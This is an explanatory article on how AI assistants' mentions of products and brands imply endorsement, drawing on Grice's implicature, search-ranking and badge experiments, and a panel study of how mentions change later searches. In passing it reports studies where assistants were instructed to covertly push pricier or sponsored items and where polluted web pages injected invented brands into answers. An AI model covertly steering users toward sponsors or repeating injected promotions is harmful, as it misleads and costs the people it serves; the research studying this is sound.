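# Implicit endorsement when AI assistants name products, methods and brands

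## What it means for an assistant to endorse something by naming it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in conversation, by text or speech. People ask them what to buy, how to do their work and whom to hire, and the answers often name products, methods and companies. An implicit endorsement is approval that a reader infers from such a mention, although the assistant has not stated it.

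*From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) gives a simple example. (Iannelli and Ai both work at Scrunch AI, a firm that sells companies help with their visibility in AI answers.) A user asks "What running watch should I buy?" and the assistant answers "Garmin, Coros, or Polar." The assistant lists three brands without claiming that their watches are accurate, durable or worth the money, but a reader can easily come away believing that they are.

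Mentions, recommendations, implicit endorsements and paid endorsements are different things. A mention is any appearance of a name, as when an assistant explains that watches from makers like Garmin work out a runner's pace from satellite signals. A recommendation is a mention that presents the thing as a good choice for the user. An implicit endorsement is the reader's impression that the assistant approves of the thing, which a passing mention or a bare list can create. A paid endorsement is approval that somebody has bought, and consumer law has its own definition of it. "Garmin, Coros, or Polar" could be all four at once, because wording and context determine whether a mention is also a recommendation, and the wording may not reveal whether anyone paid for it.

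Researchers who count recommendations have had to distinguish them from passing mentions. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026) counts a brand as recommended only if the answer presents it as something the user could choose, use, buy, consider or prefer. Iannelli and Ai sort mentions into recommendations, neutral name-drops and cautions, because a phrase like "your Netflix download" refers to something the user already has. Context can make a mention a recommendation even without praise. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026), a study of web pages that promote invented brands, 1,143 of the 1,154 answers that included a fake brand placed it in a numbered list. The study treats a place on the list as a recommendation because the user had asked for recommendations.

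Assistants differ in how much of an endorsement they leave the reader to infer. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, three times each, in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*. Of the 836 answers they got, 700 recommended a product or brand. Within those 700, ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person ("my pick would be...") 79% of the time, Gemini 7% and AI Overviews 2%. Gemini still labelled some product "best" in 43% of cases, and AI Overviews did so in 48%.

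### From a name to a good choice

The usual account of how people get from words to unstated meanings comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. Conversation, Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued, is normally a cooperative effort, and participants expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires at that point. Grice called this the cooperative principle and grouped the more specific expectations, or maxims, under four headings:

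- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Grice's best-known example involves a vendor. A stands beside a stranded car and says, "I am out of petrol." B replies, "There is a garage round the corner." B has not said that the garage is open or has petrol to sell. But the remark would be irrelevant unless B thought both were at least possible, so A may take B to mean that they are. Grice called a meaning conveyed this way an implicature. People process implicatures all the time and are mostly unaware of doing so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry.

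The same reasoning, spelled out for the watch, goes like this:

1. The user asked which watch to buy, and the assistant replied with "Garmin".
2. The user has no reason to doubt that the assistant is trying to help, so the name must bear on the purchase (Relation).
3. It bears on the purchase only if a Garmin would suit someone who asks this question.
4. A cooperative speaker would not suggest that without adequate evidence, so there is evidence (Quality).
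5. A cooperative speaker who knew of a clearly better watch would have named it (Quantity).
6. So a Garmin is a good choice, and perhaps one of the best.

*Optimal Assertions, and what they Implicate*, by Benz and van Rooij, shows how much this assumes by modelling a question as a decision problem. The inquirer must choose an action a, whose payoff U(a, w) depends on the state of the world w. After hearing an answer f, the inquirer takes the action a(f) with the highest expected payoff, where the expected payoff of a is the sum over possible worlds v of P(v | f) × U(a, v). The expert wants the inquirer to do well, can predict a(f) for each possible answer, and picks the true answer that leads to the best result. Let O(a) be the set of worlds in which no other action beats a. If the expert knows which action is best, the answer will lead the inquirer to a best action, so the inquirer can conclude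 that the actual world lies in O(a(f)). In plain words, the action prompted by the answer is among the best available.

Benz and van Rooij set the stranded driver's payoff for walking to the garage at 10 if it has petrol and −1 if it does not, and the payoff for staying put at 0. An expert who knew that the garage had no petrol would not have sent the driver there, so merely mentioning the garage implies that it has petrol.

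The model also limits what can be inferred from an omission. A tourist in Amsterdam asks where to buy Italian wine, and a local says "At the central station." The Bijenkorf, a department store, may sell it too, but the tourist needs only one shop, so the answer does not rule out others. Linguists call this a "mention-some" answer. Watches, though, differ in quality and the buyer wants a good one, so omitting a name starts to look like a negative verdict. That inference is step 5, and it requires an expert who has compared the whole field.

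### Where the inference breaks

The derivation depends on three assumptions: the speaker shares the asker's interest, knows what the asker needs, and knows which option is best. A friend who runs, has owned several watches and knows your budget comes close to meeting them. An assistant can also come close when the question is narrow. If someone asks which program opens a Photoshop file and the assistant names Photoshop, they can safely conclude that Photoshop will open it, though not that it is worth the price. With open shopping questions, all three assumptions are doubtful because of how an assistant produces its answer.

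A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next, based on the text it has been given. A brand name can enter its answer by three routes. Model memory is what the model retains from training. Web retrieval fetches pages while the assistant is answering and gives their text to the model. The system prompt is a set of instructions from the company running the assistant, which the user usually does not see. Readers can seldom tell from the finished answer which route a name took. One test set-up in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* gave the model the user's question and ten retrieved passages, and instructed it not to mention the retrieval. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the version of ChatGPT offered to software developers retrieved about 37 pages per question and cited about three.

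An assistant that names an option doesn't necessarily know that it is the best one. A model can produce a name because it appears often in the training text, which is evidence that the option is well known but only weak evidence that it is good. Zac and Gal gave 265 people 15 euros each to spend on a piece of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Those who shopped with an AI assistant spent more than those who used ordinary search, but the items they bought had no better user ratings. The difference in spending was largest for a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had told to promote more expensive items. Zac and Gal attribute part of the effect to product selection, because Amazon's search favours best sellers while the assistants drew attention to established brands. User ratings are a rough measure of quality, but these results don't support the idea that a product named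 by an assistant is the better buy.

Inconsistency is another warning sign. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same question twice, on average only 18% of all the products named appeared in both answers. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because they counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Some variation is harmless, since several watches may be equally good, but an expert who knew the single best one would probably name it both times.

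The user's needs are often just as unclear to the assistant. ChatGPT asked a clarifying question in 82% of the answers that recommended something, and Gemini in 94%. Both named their recommendations in the same answer, before the user could say anything about budget, wrist size or phone.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that the word "assistant" implies cooperation and that users commonly assume the responses are roughly objective. Advertising gives the company behind the assistant a reason to make it less cooperative and less objective. They use Grice's maxims to build seven scenarios in which the company's interests conflict with the user's. In their tests, a line in the system prompt was enough to set up a sponsorship.

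An assistant may also name a product only as an illustration. Suppose someone asks how running watches measure pace, and the assistant uses a Garmin as its example. Step 3 fails here because the name is relevant for being familiar and making the explanation concrete, whether or not the watch is any good. A reader who later buys a Garmin because of that answer has inferred an endorsement from an example.

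People usually signal when their evidence is weak. In another of Grice's examples, A asks where a friend lives and B answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." B cannot be more precise without breaking the maxim of Quality, so A can infer that B doesn't know exactly where the friend lives. A language model can write "Garmin" as fluently on weak evidence as on strong. Grice observed that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim is liable to mislead, and an unsupported brand name in a confident list can mislead readers in the same way.

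A reader can infer an endorsement when an assistant names something, even if the assistant means nothing by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry separates what a speaker implicates from what a hearer infers, and the inference needs only a hearer who treats the assistant as a cooperative speaker. *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (2021) uses Grice's theory in this way, to study how people perceive their conversations with AI. Whether the assistant itself implicates anything is less clear. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) objects that Grice's theory presupposes human rationality and a norm of truth, whereas the norm behind a model's output may only be the probability of words. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) notes wide agreement that models have no genuine intent when they appear to play with Grice's maxims. If so, an assistant may not implicate anything,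 because a speaker implicates something by meaning it. It is then more useful to ask whether the reader's conclusion is supported than what the assistant meant.

A speaker can also cancel an implicature by disowning it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this when it names laboratory equipment. Its *Software Disclaimer* explains that the names are there "to foster understanding" and imply neither endorsement nor that the equipment is the best available. Stock caveats such as "test it yourself" or "no product is perfect" do much less because, unlike NIST's disclaimer, they don't deny that the item was picked for its merit. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) still counts an answer with either caveat as an endorsement, on the ground that the recommendation has already reached the user.

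### Products, methods and vendors

A US Commerce Department notice, NOAA's *Disclaimer*, covers products, processes, services and firms in a single sentence. Readers infer rather different things from each.

When an assistant names a product, users mostly infer that it suits their needs and is good value. Running watches clearly exist and tell the time, so the buyer only risks getting a worse or more expensive watch than necessary.

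When an assistant names a professional method, a reader may also infer that the method works, depending on what the question was. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's assistant Claude should behave, allows Claude to explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot predicts anything. The question is asked within the practice of tarot, and the user can still ask whether tarot works. Likewise, an assistant can tell a manager what the four letters of a Myers-Briggs personality type stand for without discussing whether the test is valid. But if the manager asks how to choose between job applicants and the assistant answers "a Myers-Briggs test", the answer implies that the test is suitable for choosing people. Anthropic rules out creating false impressions through "misleading implicature" as well as through false statements.

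Naming a vendor works like mentioning the garage in Grice's example. An assistant that names a payroll firm in reply to "Who could take over our payroll?" suggests that the firm is still trading, takes on clients of this size and will behave decently once it has the contract. Some of that changes from month to month, and a model's memory goes out of date. Retrieval can help with opening hours and prices, but much less with how a firm will treat its next customer.

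### Three senses of neutrality

People who want assistants to be neutral about brands may want any of three things, and an assistant can deliver one without the others.

One test is whether an assistant treats equal products equally. If two watches match in everything that matters to the user, the assistant should be equally likely to name either, regardless of brand. A model that favours the brand that appeared most often in its training data fails this test, even if nobody paid for that preference.

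Another is independence from payment, meaning that the answer would be the same if nobody had paid for it. Wu and colleagues test this with two flights, where the sponsored one costs much more. They choose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial so that a model's bias toward a particular airline isn't mistaken for a bias toward sponsors. An assistant could pass this test and still recommend the same few famous brands to everyone.

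The remaining sense is declining to name anything. This treats all brands alike and leaves a sponsor nothing to buy, but it doesn't help the person who asked about running watches to choose one. Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, and considers it a breach of honesty to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people. Declining also isn't neutral in its effects, because a buyer who gets no names will probably fall back on brands they already know.

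## What search engines and online shops showed about position and labels

A search engine has to put one link first, and an online shop has to put some product at the top of the page. For about two decades, researchers have studied how this affects people's choices. The main difficulty is that a good ranking puts good items at the top, so people who click the first link may be deferring to the ranking, or they may have judged for themselves that the link is the best. To separate these two explanations, researchers change the order or add a label without changing the items.

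### Reordering Google's results

Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007) varied the order of Google's results in *In Google we trust*. According to The Cornell Daily Sun (2007), the participants were 22 Cornell undergraduates, who each had ten questions to answer. Some saw the usual order, some saw the first two results swapped, and some saw the whole page reversed, while a camera tracked their eyes. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the descriptions there were less relevant to the question.

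Members of the same team give click counts for what appears to be the same experiment in an earlier paper, Joachims, Granka and colleagues' *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005). Software sitting between the students and Google rearranged the pages, and no student suspected it. Separate judges then ordered the descriptions by how promising they looked. The comparison focuses on the top two results, because people looked at both about equally often. The usual and swapped pages together give these totals for searches in which a student clicked only one of the two:

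| Judges' view | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| First result more relevant | 34 | 2 |
| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 |
| Second result more relevant | 15 | 9 |

Students mostly clicked the first result even when the second was better, a tendency Joachims and colleagues called "trust bias". If position made no difference, the bottom row would mirror the top one. The numbers are small and come from very few people, but the students clearly noticed quality too. When the order of the results was reversed, they looked at more of them, and the average position of their clicks moved from 2.66 to 4.03. They still got less relevant results than the other students.

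In April 2016 Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany and got a different result for clicks, reported in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. The result that Google ranked first drew about 80% of first clicks when it was shown at the top of the page, about 55% in second place and about 50% at the very bottom. Position had more influence than relevance on where the students looked, but relevance had far more influence on what they clicked. Most of these students were taking library and information subjects, so they may have searched more carefully than other people would. They also rated the relevance of the results themselves after searching, which Schultheiß and colleagues consider an advantage, though having clicked a link could also lead a student to rate it higher.

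*Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2023) found that people clicked higher results more often but didn't rate them as more trustworthy. The 3,196 participants saw imitation search pages about Covid-19 with the accurate results in random order, picked one result to click, and then rated how trustworthy some of the results were. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also point out that the trust in Pan's title is trust in Google's ability to rank. A person can expect the first link to be the most relevant without expecting it to be the most reliable.

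### Rankings and votes

Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, studied whether search rankings affect voting preferences, which are more consequential than clicks. They ran five randomised, double-blind experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, using rankings that favoured one candidate. These rankings shifted preferences by 20% or more, and by much more in some demographic groups. The researchers could also mask the bias so that people showed no awareness of it.

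In an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, the 8.6% who recognised that the search results were slanted moved, on average, even further towards the favoured candidate than everyone else did. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a later replication, suggests that people may trust computer output too much but does not settle the reason.

*This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) investigated why biased rankings affect attitudes on debated topics, and its results suggested that order effects might not be the cause. Exploratory analyses suggested instead that people adopted whichever view was most common among the results they examined. A ranking can have this effect by influencing which results people read.

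### Hotels in random order

The best evidence about purchases comes from Expedia, an online travel agent. It showed hotels to some customers in its usual order of relevance and to others in random order. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) analysed 166,036 of these searches, made between November 2012 and June 2013. Just under a third listed hotels in random order. The average search showed 27 hotels, and the average hotel cost about $160 a night.

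In the random lists, a hotel's position was unrelated to its quality, but shoppers still clicked more on hotels near the top. After allowing for price, stars, reviews and other differences, they were 6.2 percentage points more likely to click a hotel in the first five positions than one in position 21 or below. The advantage was 2.7 percentage points for positions 6 to 10, and less than 1 point for positions 16 to 20.

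When Expedia listed hotels in random order, position affected which hotels shoppers clicked on, but shoppers booked about the same share of the hotels they clicked at every position. In Expedia's usual ranking, higher hotels got more clicks and also more bookings per click, because Expedia had put the hotels people wanted near the top. An analyst with data only from the usual ranking would have attributed some of the effect of quality to position. The published 2018 version of *The Power of Rankings* puts the average position effect at $1.92. Some earlier estimates, made without random ordering, were as high as $35.

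Expedia released only searches with at least one click, so the results leave out people who looked at the list and clicked nothing. The released data also include a disproportionate number of searches that ended in a booking.

### Why the top has authority

Ursu considers three reasons why people might click near the top:

- It takes effort to look further down.
- Shoppers expect the higher hotels to be better.
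- Shoppers get more satisfaction from a hotel because it ranks highly.

Ursu found that Expedia shoppers who clicked on a hotel were no more likely to book it if it ranked high. To test whether rankings affect clicks through effort or expectations, Ursu used advertisements that Expedia often placed in certain positions, such as the fifth. Each advertisement offered an unnamed hotel at a discount. An advertisement in the fifth position pushed the fifth-ranked hotel down to sixth place on the page. The hotel's ranking hadn't changed, so shoppers had no reason to think less of it, but it took slightly more effort to reach. Shoppers clicked on hotels less often when an advertisement had pushed them down. Ursu concludes that rankings influence people by saving them effort.

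This counts against treating every top position as an implicit endorsement. People may choose from the top of a list because it is convenient, without taking the order as a recommendation. But convenience can't easily explain the Cornell study, where students looked at the first two search results about equally often and still preferred the first. The two tasks may differ in how much people can judge for themselves. Expedia shows each hotel's price, stars and review score, while a search result shows a few lines of text about a page the reader hasn't opened. People would plausibly rely more on the ranking when they have less other information.

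Epstein's research group has proposed how people might learn this trust. According to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and the correct answer is always in the top result. People are rewarded day after day for relying on the top result, and they keep doing so when they ask "What is the best guitar brand?" That question has no single correct answer, so a search engine's good record on state capitals is little reason to trust its ranking of guitars. If the account is right, it should also apply to assistants, because people ask them for simple facts too and often get the right answer.

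### What a badge adds

Shops also single out products with labels, and the best known is "Amazon's Choice". In 2019 two US senators wrote to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, that some shoppers see the label as Amazon's own recommendation and may think labeled products are the best available. The senators cited a consultancy's estimate that the label could raise sales by as much as 300% (Fortune, 2019). That week Digiday's *Amazon offered vendors 'Amazon's Choice' labels in return for ad spending* reported that Amazon had once let some suppliers bid for the label.

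Sales figures for badged products have the same problem as clicks on top results, since shops tend to badge things that already sell. Bairathi, Zhang and Lambrecht (2024), in *The Value of Platform Endorsement*, avoided this with an experiment on a large website where freelancers sell services such as translation and graphic design. An algorithm chose high-quality services based on factors including price, ratings and completed orders, and freelancers couldn't pay to be chosen. For 27 days in 2019, the site randomly divided 598,772 users into two groups. Both got results from the same ranking algorithm, but only one saw a badge on the chosen services. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from the badge.

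Bairathi and colleagues compared users who saw a badge with users who saw an eligible service without one, adjusting for remaining differences between them. The badge raised clicks on the chosen services by 25.0% and sales by 40.6%, so orders per click must have risen by roughly 12%. Position did not raise orders per click in Ursu's random hotel lists. The badge appeared on the results page but not on the page describing the service, so it seems to have acted more as an endorsement than a convenience, still influencing people after they had clicked through and could read the details.

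Users also placed 3.1% more orders for services without a badge. These made up two thirds of all the additional orders because there were so many more unbadged services. Bairathi and colleagues found signs that the badges had improved people's opinion of everything on the site. However, unbadged services listed close to a badged one lost clicks and orders.

The evidence on "Amazon's Choice" is less precise. Lill, Gallitz and colleagues (2026), in *How Platform Endorsement Shapes Consumer Search and Choice in Online Retail*, tracked more than 90,000 products for 50 days and found the badge on about 1.3% of them. Badged products tended to be cheaper and better rated, and Amazon was more likely to sell or deliver them. *The Power of the Badge*, a summary of the research, reports that when a product lost its badge, it kept its improved place in the search results but lost the boost in sales.

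Lill and colleagues also gave shoppers a browser extension that could hide the badge on real Amazon pages or move it to another product. Shoppers were 15.8 percentage points more likely to click badged products than others, and 11.6 percentage points more likely to add them to the basket. With the badge hidden or moved, 53% of the advantage in clicks and 42% of the advantage in basket additions remained, so around half of the badge's apparent effect was due to the product itself. Lill and colleagues stress that these estimates are uncertain, because search position, ratings and Amazon's delivery labels also compete for shoppers' attention.

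### When the owner of the ranking has something to sell

A company that runs a ranking and also sells something listed in it has a reason to favour itself. In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google about €2.4 billion for favouring its own service for comparing products from different online shops. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024) summarises the case. In 13 European countries, Google gave its service a better position and a more attractive presentation on its general search pages. It placed its own results prominently, in boxes with pictures and text, while competing services appeared as plain blue links. Google's algorithms could push those links further down the page, but not Google's own results.

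Google and its parent company, Alphabet, challenged the decision. In November 2021 the EU's General Court upheld the fine but annulled part of the decision, finding it unproven that the practice had even potential anticompetitive effects on the general search market. The companies appealed again, and on 10 September 2024 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal. It held that Google's conduct was discriminatory in this market and these circumstances, and was not competition on the merits. It did not rule that a dominant company may never treat its own products better than its competitors'.

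The judgment is about competition, and a ranking can favour its owner without giving every shopper a worse product. *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) found that Amazon ranked its own brands above products with similar observable characteristics. The extra prominence was 30% to 60% of what sponsored products received. But in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (2025), the same economists found that moving Amazon's brands down the results did not make shoppers better off. Some people prefer those brands and benefit from finding them quickly.

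Regulators have still moved against the practice. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the large platforms it calls gatekeepers from ranking their own products more favourably than similar ones from other companies. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging that it favours its own products over ones it knows are of better quality (Waldfogel, 2024).

### How far the comparison with assistants holds

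An assistant usually names far fewer options than a results page, so the effort of looking down a list matters less. Reading all three names in "Garmin, Coros, or Polar" takes a second. Consistent with this, the order of mention has made no reliable difference in tests of assistants' answers. Finding a fourth brand takes more effort, because the user has to think of it, ask again or search elsewhere. Ursu's results therefore suggest that whether an assistant names a brand matters more than where the brand appears in the answer.

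Users also can't see what the assistant left out. When the results page was reversed, the German students could still find the best result at the bottom and compare its description with the others. Someone who gets three watches from an assistant has no fuller list to check. If people adopt the view that dominates what they read, as the exploratory results from Draws and colleagues suggest, a short answer from a single source could influence them strongly.

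Search engines have already moved some way in this direction by putting direct answers in a box above the links. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* reports an experiment in which 421 people, about half of whom saw an answer box, used biased search results about political candidates. Those with the box opened 3.35 results on average, compared with 4.25 for those without it. The shift towards the favoured candidate was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, but that difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that adding the box made the biased results more persuasive.

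ChatGPT's phrase "my pick would be" is more like a shop badge than a position in a list, because it singles something out as a good choice. The freelance experiment suggests that this can affect what people buy as well as what they look at. But each page in that experiment had at most one badge, which appeared next to the price and the average rating. Assistants praise products more freely, and the assistant that picks the product also writes the reasons for buying it. Zac and Gal found slightly more positive and emotionally engaging language in conversations with assistants instructed to steer the shopper. One assistant told a shopper who wanted a black T-shirt that spending a bit more "might save you in the long run".

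How much people say they trust a source seems to be a poor guide to how much it influences them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had earlier found that people using web search clicked more on the top results without trusting them more. In Zac and Gal's clothing experiment, shoppers who used an assistant reported less trust and found the task harder than those who used ordinary search, but they still spent more. Those whose assistant promoted expensive items spent over one euro more on average and did not notice the steering. The experiment had no group that took advice from a person, so it doesn't compare assistants with friends or salespeople. People might also behave differently when buying something more expensive than a T-shirt.

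## How much a mention changes what people do

The effect of a name in an ordinary conversation is hard to measure because people usually leave the conversation before they act on it. Someone reads "Garmin, Coros, or Polar", opens Google and types "Garmin". Garmin's website then records a visitor from Google, with no sign that an assistant was involved. To link the visit to the assistant, a researcher has to see both the conversation and the browsing that followed.

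Iannelli and Ai used a panel of people in two English-speaking markets who had agreed to share both their browsing records and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They left out Google's AI Overviews because a question there is itself a Google search, so a rise in searches would have appeared automatically.

They worked from a list of well-known consumer brands. Whenever an assistant named one, they checked whether the user did any of three things in the next seven days:

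- searched Google for the brand's name
- visited the brand's own website
- opened a page on a retailer's site whose web address contained the brand's name

The last of these undercounts, because some Amazon product pages have no brand in their address.

### Calculating the lift

People search for famous brands all the time, so one search after an answer proves little. Iannelli and Ai therefore compare the week after the answer with three earlier weeks in the same person's records. They call the average difference the lift:

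lift = (1/N) × Σ [ Y(T, T+7) − ⅓ × ( Y(T−14, T−7) + Y(T−21, T−14) + Y(T−28, T−21) ) ]

N is the number of cases, where each case is one brand in one answer to one user. T is the time of the answer, in days. Y(start, end) is 1 if the user took the action being measured at least once between start and end, and 0 if not. Σ sums the bracketed expression over all cases.

Suppose an assistant recommends Garmin to someone who searched for it in one of the three earlier weeks and searches for it again in the week after the recommendation. That person contributes 1 − ⅓ = ⅔. Someone who searched in none of the four weeks contributes 0, and someone who searched in one earlier week but not in the week after contributes −⅓.

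Averaged over all cases, the lift is just the difference between two percentages. Among users who had shown no recent interest in a brand, 7.2% searched for it in the week after an assistant recommended it, compared with 2.9% in the earlier weeks:

7.2% − 2.9% = 4.3 pp

About 72 of every 1,000 recommendations were followed by a search. If the earlier weeks are a reliable baseline, about 29 of those searches would have happened anyway, and the recommendations prompted the other 43 (95% confidence interval 31 to 55).

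All the periods have to be the same length. People have more chances to search in a week than in a day, so comparing the day after an answer with an earlier week would make the effect look too small, or even negative.

### Recommendations and bare mentions

A small language model sorted the mentions. Fewer than one in ten were recommendations ("consider the Garmin Forerunner"), cautions were rare, and the rest were neutral ("you can use Samsung Pay"). These are the results for users with no recent interest in the brand:

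| Within a week, the user... | Recommendation | Lift | Neutral mention | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| searched for the brand | 2.9% → 7.2% | +4.3 pp | 2.5% → 4.3% | +1.8 pp |
| visited the brand's site | 3.1% → 5.5% | +2.4 pp | 2.7% → 3.8% | +1.1 pp |
| visited a retailer's page for it | 0.8% → 1.8% | +1.0 pp | 0.4% → 0.7% | +0.3 pp |

Recommendations had at least twice the lift of neutral mentions. But neutral mentions also had some lift, which is the most direct evidence that they may change what people do.

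Sorting errors can't explain the neutral lift. When Iannelli and Ai had a stronger model re-sort a sample, the two models agreed on 90% of mentions. The small model had labeled as neutral about a quarter of the mentions that the stronger model labeled as recommendations. But recommendations are so rare that the mislabeled ones would make up only a few percent of the neutral group. Errors in both directions also make recommendations and neutral mentions look more alike, so the real gap between them may be wider than the table shows.

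A bigger doubt is that an assistant often names a brand because the user has just asked about it, and a user who asks about Samsung may well search for Samsung later whatever the assistant replies. Iannelli and Ai checked this for recommendations by keeping only answers where the user hadn't named the brand. The lifts fell somewhat, to 3.4 points for searches, 2.2 for site visits and 0.7 for retailer pages. The lifts from neutral mentions might shrink in the same way.

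Some people search for a name because they think the assistant approves of it, and others because they want to know what it is. The lift in searches includes both groups, so it measures how much a mention draws attention to the name, and only indirectly whether people take the mention as advice.

### Existing customers

Across all users and mentions, Iannelli and Ai found lifts of 2.1 points for searches, 2.4 for the brand's own site and 0.5 for retailer pages. Much of the lift came from people who already used the brand. A Netflix subscriber, for example, will probably visit Netflix in any given week, whether or not an assistant mentions "your Netflix download".

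In the three days before an assistant named a brand, visits to the brand's site were already 1.7 points above their usual level, and the answer can't have caused those earlier visits. Subtracting this earlier rise, and the small change for similar brands that the answer didn't name, leaves an increase of about 0.5 points for site visits and 0.1 for retailer pages.

The results in the table therefore leave out anyone who had searched for the brand, visited its site or opened a retailer's page for it in the previous week. Iannelli and Ai call the remaining users "non-customers", though they warn that the term covers only what the panel could observe, so a runner who wears a Garmin every day counts as a non-customer if they hadn't looked it up in the previous week.

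These users have no recent visits by definition, so a flat line before the answer can't serve as a check, as Iannelli and Ai acknowledge. When they required four quiet weeks instead of one, the lifts for searches and site visits rose to 5.4 and 4.5 points. But all three comparison weeks fall within those four weeks, so the baseline should then be zero as well, and that alone could explain the increase.

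A mention by the assistant seemed to have little effect on people who were already customers. This analysis covered users who had visited the brand's site or a retailer's page for it one to two months earlier. In the three days after a mention, their visits to the brand's site were 4.7 points above the usual level, but only about 0.4 points above the three days before the mention. Their interest had mostly risen before the assistant named the brand.

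### Brands the answer left out

People also browse more around the time they use an assistant. Within a day of an answer, visits to retailers rose by 3.3 points even when the conversation had nothing to do with shopping, and visits to news, social and video sites rose more. Some of the lift for a brand could come from this general activity or from interest in the whole category.

Iannelli and Ai compared each recommended brand with brands of the same kind that the answer didn't name. Suppose an assistant recommends Garmin and leaves out Polar. A user who is browsing more than usual, or shopping for a running watch, should be more likely to look up either brand. If users become more likely to look up only Garmin, neither heavier browsing nor an existing interest in running watches explains the increase.

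The recommended brands gained 4.4 points in searches, 2.7 in site visits and 0.8 in retailer visits. The brands that weren't mentioned gained 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. The difference is large for searches and site visits but less certain for retailer visits, where the confidence intervals overlap. Brands mentioned neutrally gained 0.3 points in retailer visits, no more than the brands that weren't mentioned. These two figures come from different sets of answers, but they suggest that only searches and site visits provide evidence that neutral mentions have an effect.

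Iannelli and Ai then kept only users who hadn't looked at any listed brand in the category during the previous week. That left 92% of the cases, and the lifts were almost the same at 4.3, 2.9 and 0.8 points.

The evidence so far doesn't rule out that people were already interested in a brand before the assistant named it. For example, someone who admires a colleague's Garmin might ask an assistant about watches with the features they liked, get Garmin as the answer, and look it up that evening, as they would have done anyway. Comparing Garmin with Polar doesn't help, because this person was only ever interested in Garmin. Iannelli and Ai say that ruling this out would take a randomized experiment, such as one that removes a brand from some answers at random.

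### Order, familiarity and the choice of assistant

The lift in searches was 2.1 points for the brand an assistant named first, 2.0 for the second and 2.5 for brands named third or later, so order made little difference. However, these figures cover all mentions, most of them neutral references in running text, so they are weaker evidence about lists where the assistant marks its top choice as the best.

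Iannelli and Ai also thought less familiar brands might gain more from a mention, since people have more to learn about them. They measured familiarity by how many people had viewed a brand's Wikipedia page beforehand, and found almost no relationship with lift. None of the correlations was larger than 0.12 or statistically significant. But they had chosen brands that most people recognise, so the test compares famous brands with somewhat less famous ones and can't show what happens when an assistant names a company the user has never heard of.

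If a mention gives every brand about the same lift, the brands that assistants name most often will gain the most in total.

The lift differed between assistants. Searches rose by 6.6 points after ChatGPT recommended a brand and by 1.5 points after Gemini did, while Claude had too few cases to measure. People who used both ChatGPT and Gemini showed no significant difference, which suggests that the gap arose because ChatGPT's users were more active on the web, not because ChatGPT is more persuasive. Of ChatGPT's users, 20.7% clicked at least one link out of the assistant, compared with 9.5% of Gemini's.

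A further check came in spring 2026, when a training fault led ChatGPT to mention goblins and other fantasy creatures in unrelated conversations. ChatGPT users searched about 3.2 times as often as Gemini users for a creature the assistant had named. The creatures were not for sale, so the difference can't be due to ChatGPT being better at selling products.

### From a search to a purchase

Iannelli and Ai had no purchase data. Their closest measure was visits to a retailer's page for the brand, and people look at many products they never buy. An extra 10 retailer visits per 1,000 recommendations could mean several extra sales or none.

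Hardly anyone reached a brand by clicking a link in the answer. Most went through a search, and where they ended up depended on how companies sell the product. Visits rose at retailers but not at the brands' own sites for beauty products, while both rose for audio equipment.

They also tried to credit the assistant with retailer visits that came shortly after a search for the brand, which gave a lift of 0.28 points. But counting retailer visits that came before the search gave a lift of 0.36 points. They dropped the measure because it didn't separate cause from effect.

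*Straight to the Product* (2026) found that after 9.3% of answers that named a specific product, the user searched for that product by name. That is about 24 times the usual rate, which works out to around 0.4%. Once at the store, people shopped much as they normally do. People who ask an assistant about headphones are much more likely than usual to search for headphones anyway, so a comparison with an ordinary week doesn't separate that interest from the influence of the answer.

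### Who measured it

The study uses the measurement system of Scrunch AI, which employs Iannelli and Ai and whose business benefits if mentions have a large effect. Scrunch's *The prompt-to-purchase pipeline*, which presents the research to marketers, warns that brands may "undervalue and underinvest in" optimising for AI answers. It reports that people became 185% more likely to view a brand on a retailer's product page, with the share rising from 0.94% to 2.68%. The table in the research paper shows a rise from 0.8% to 1.8%, or about 125%, and in both sets of figures more than 97% of people made no such visit.

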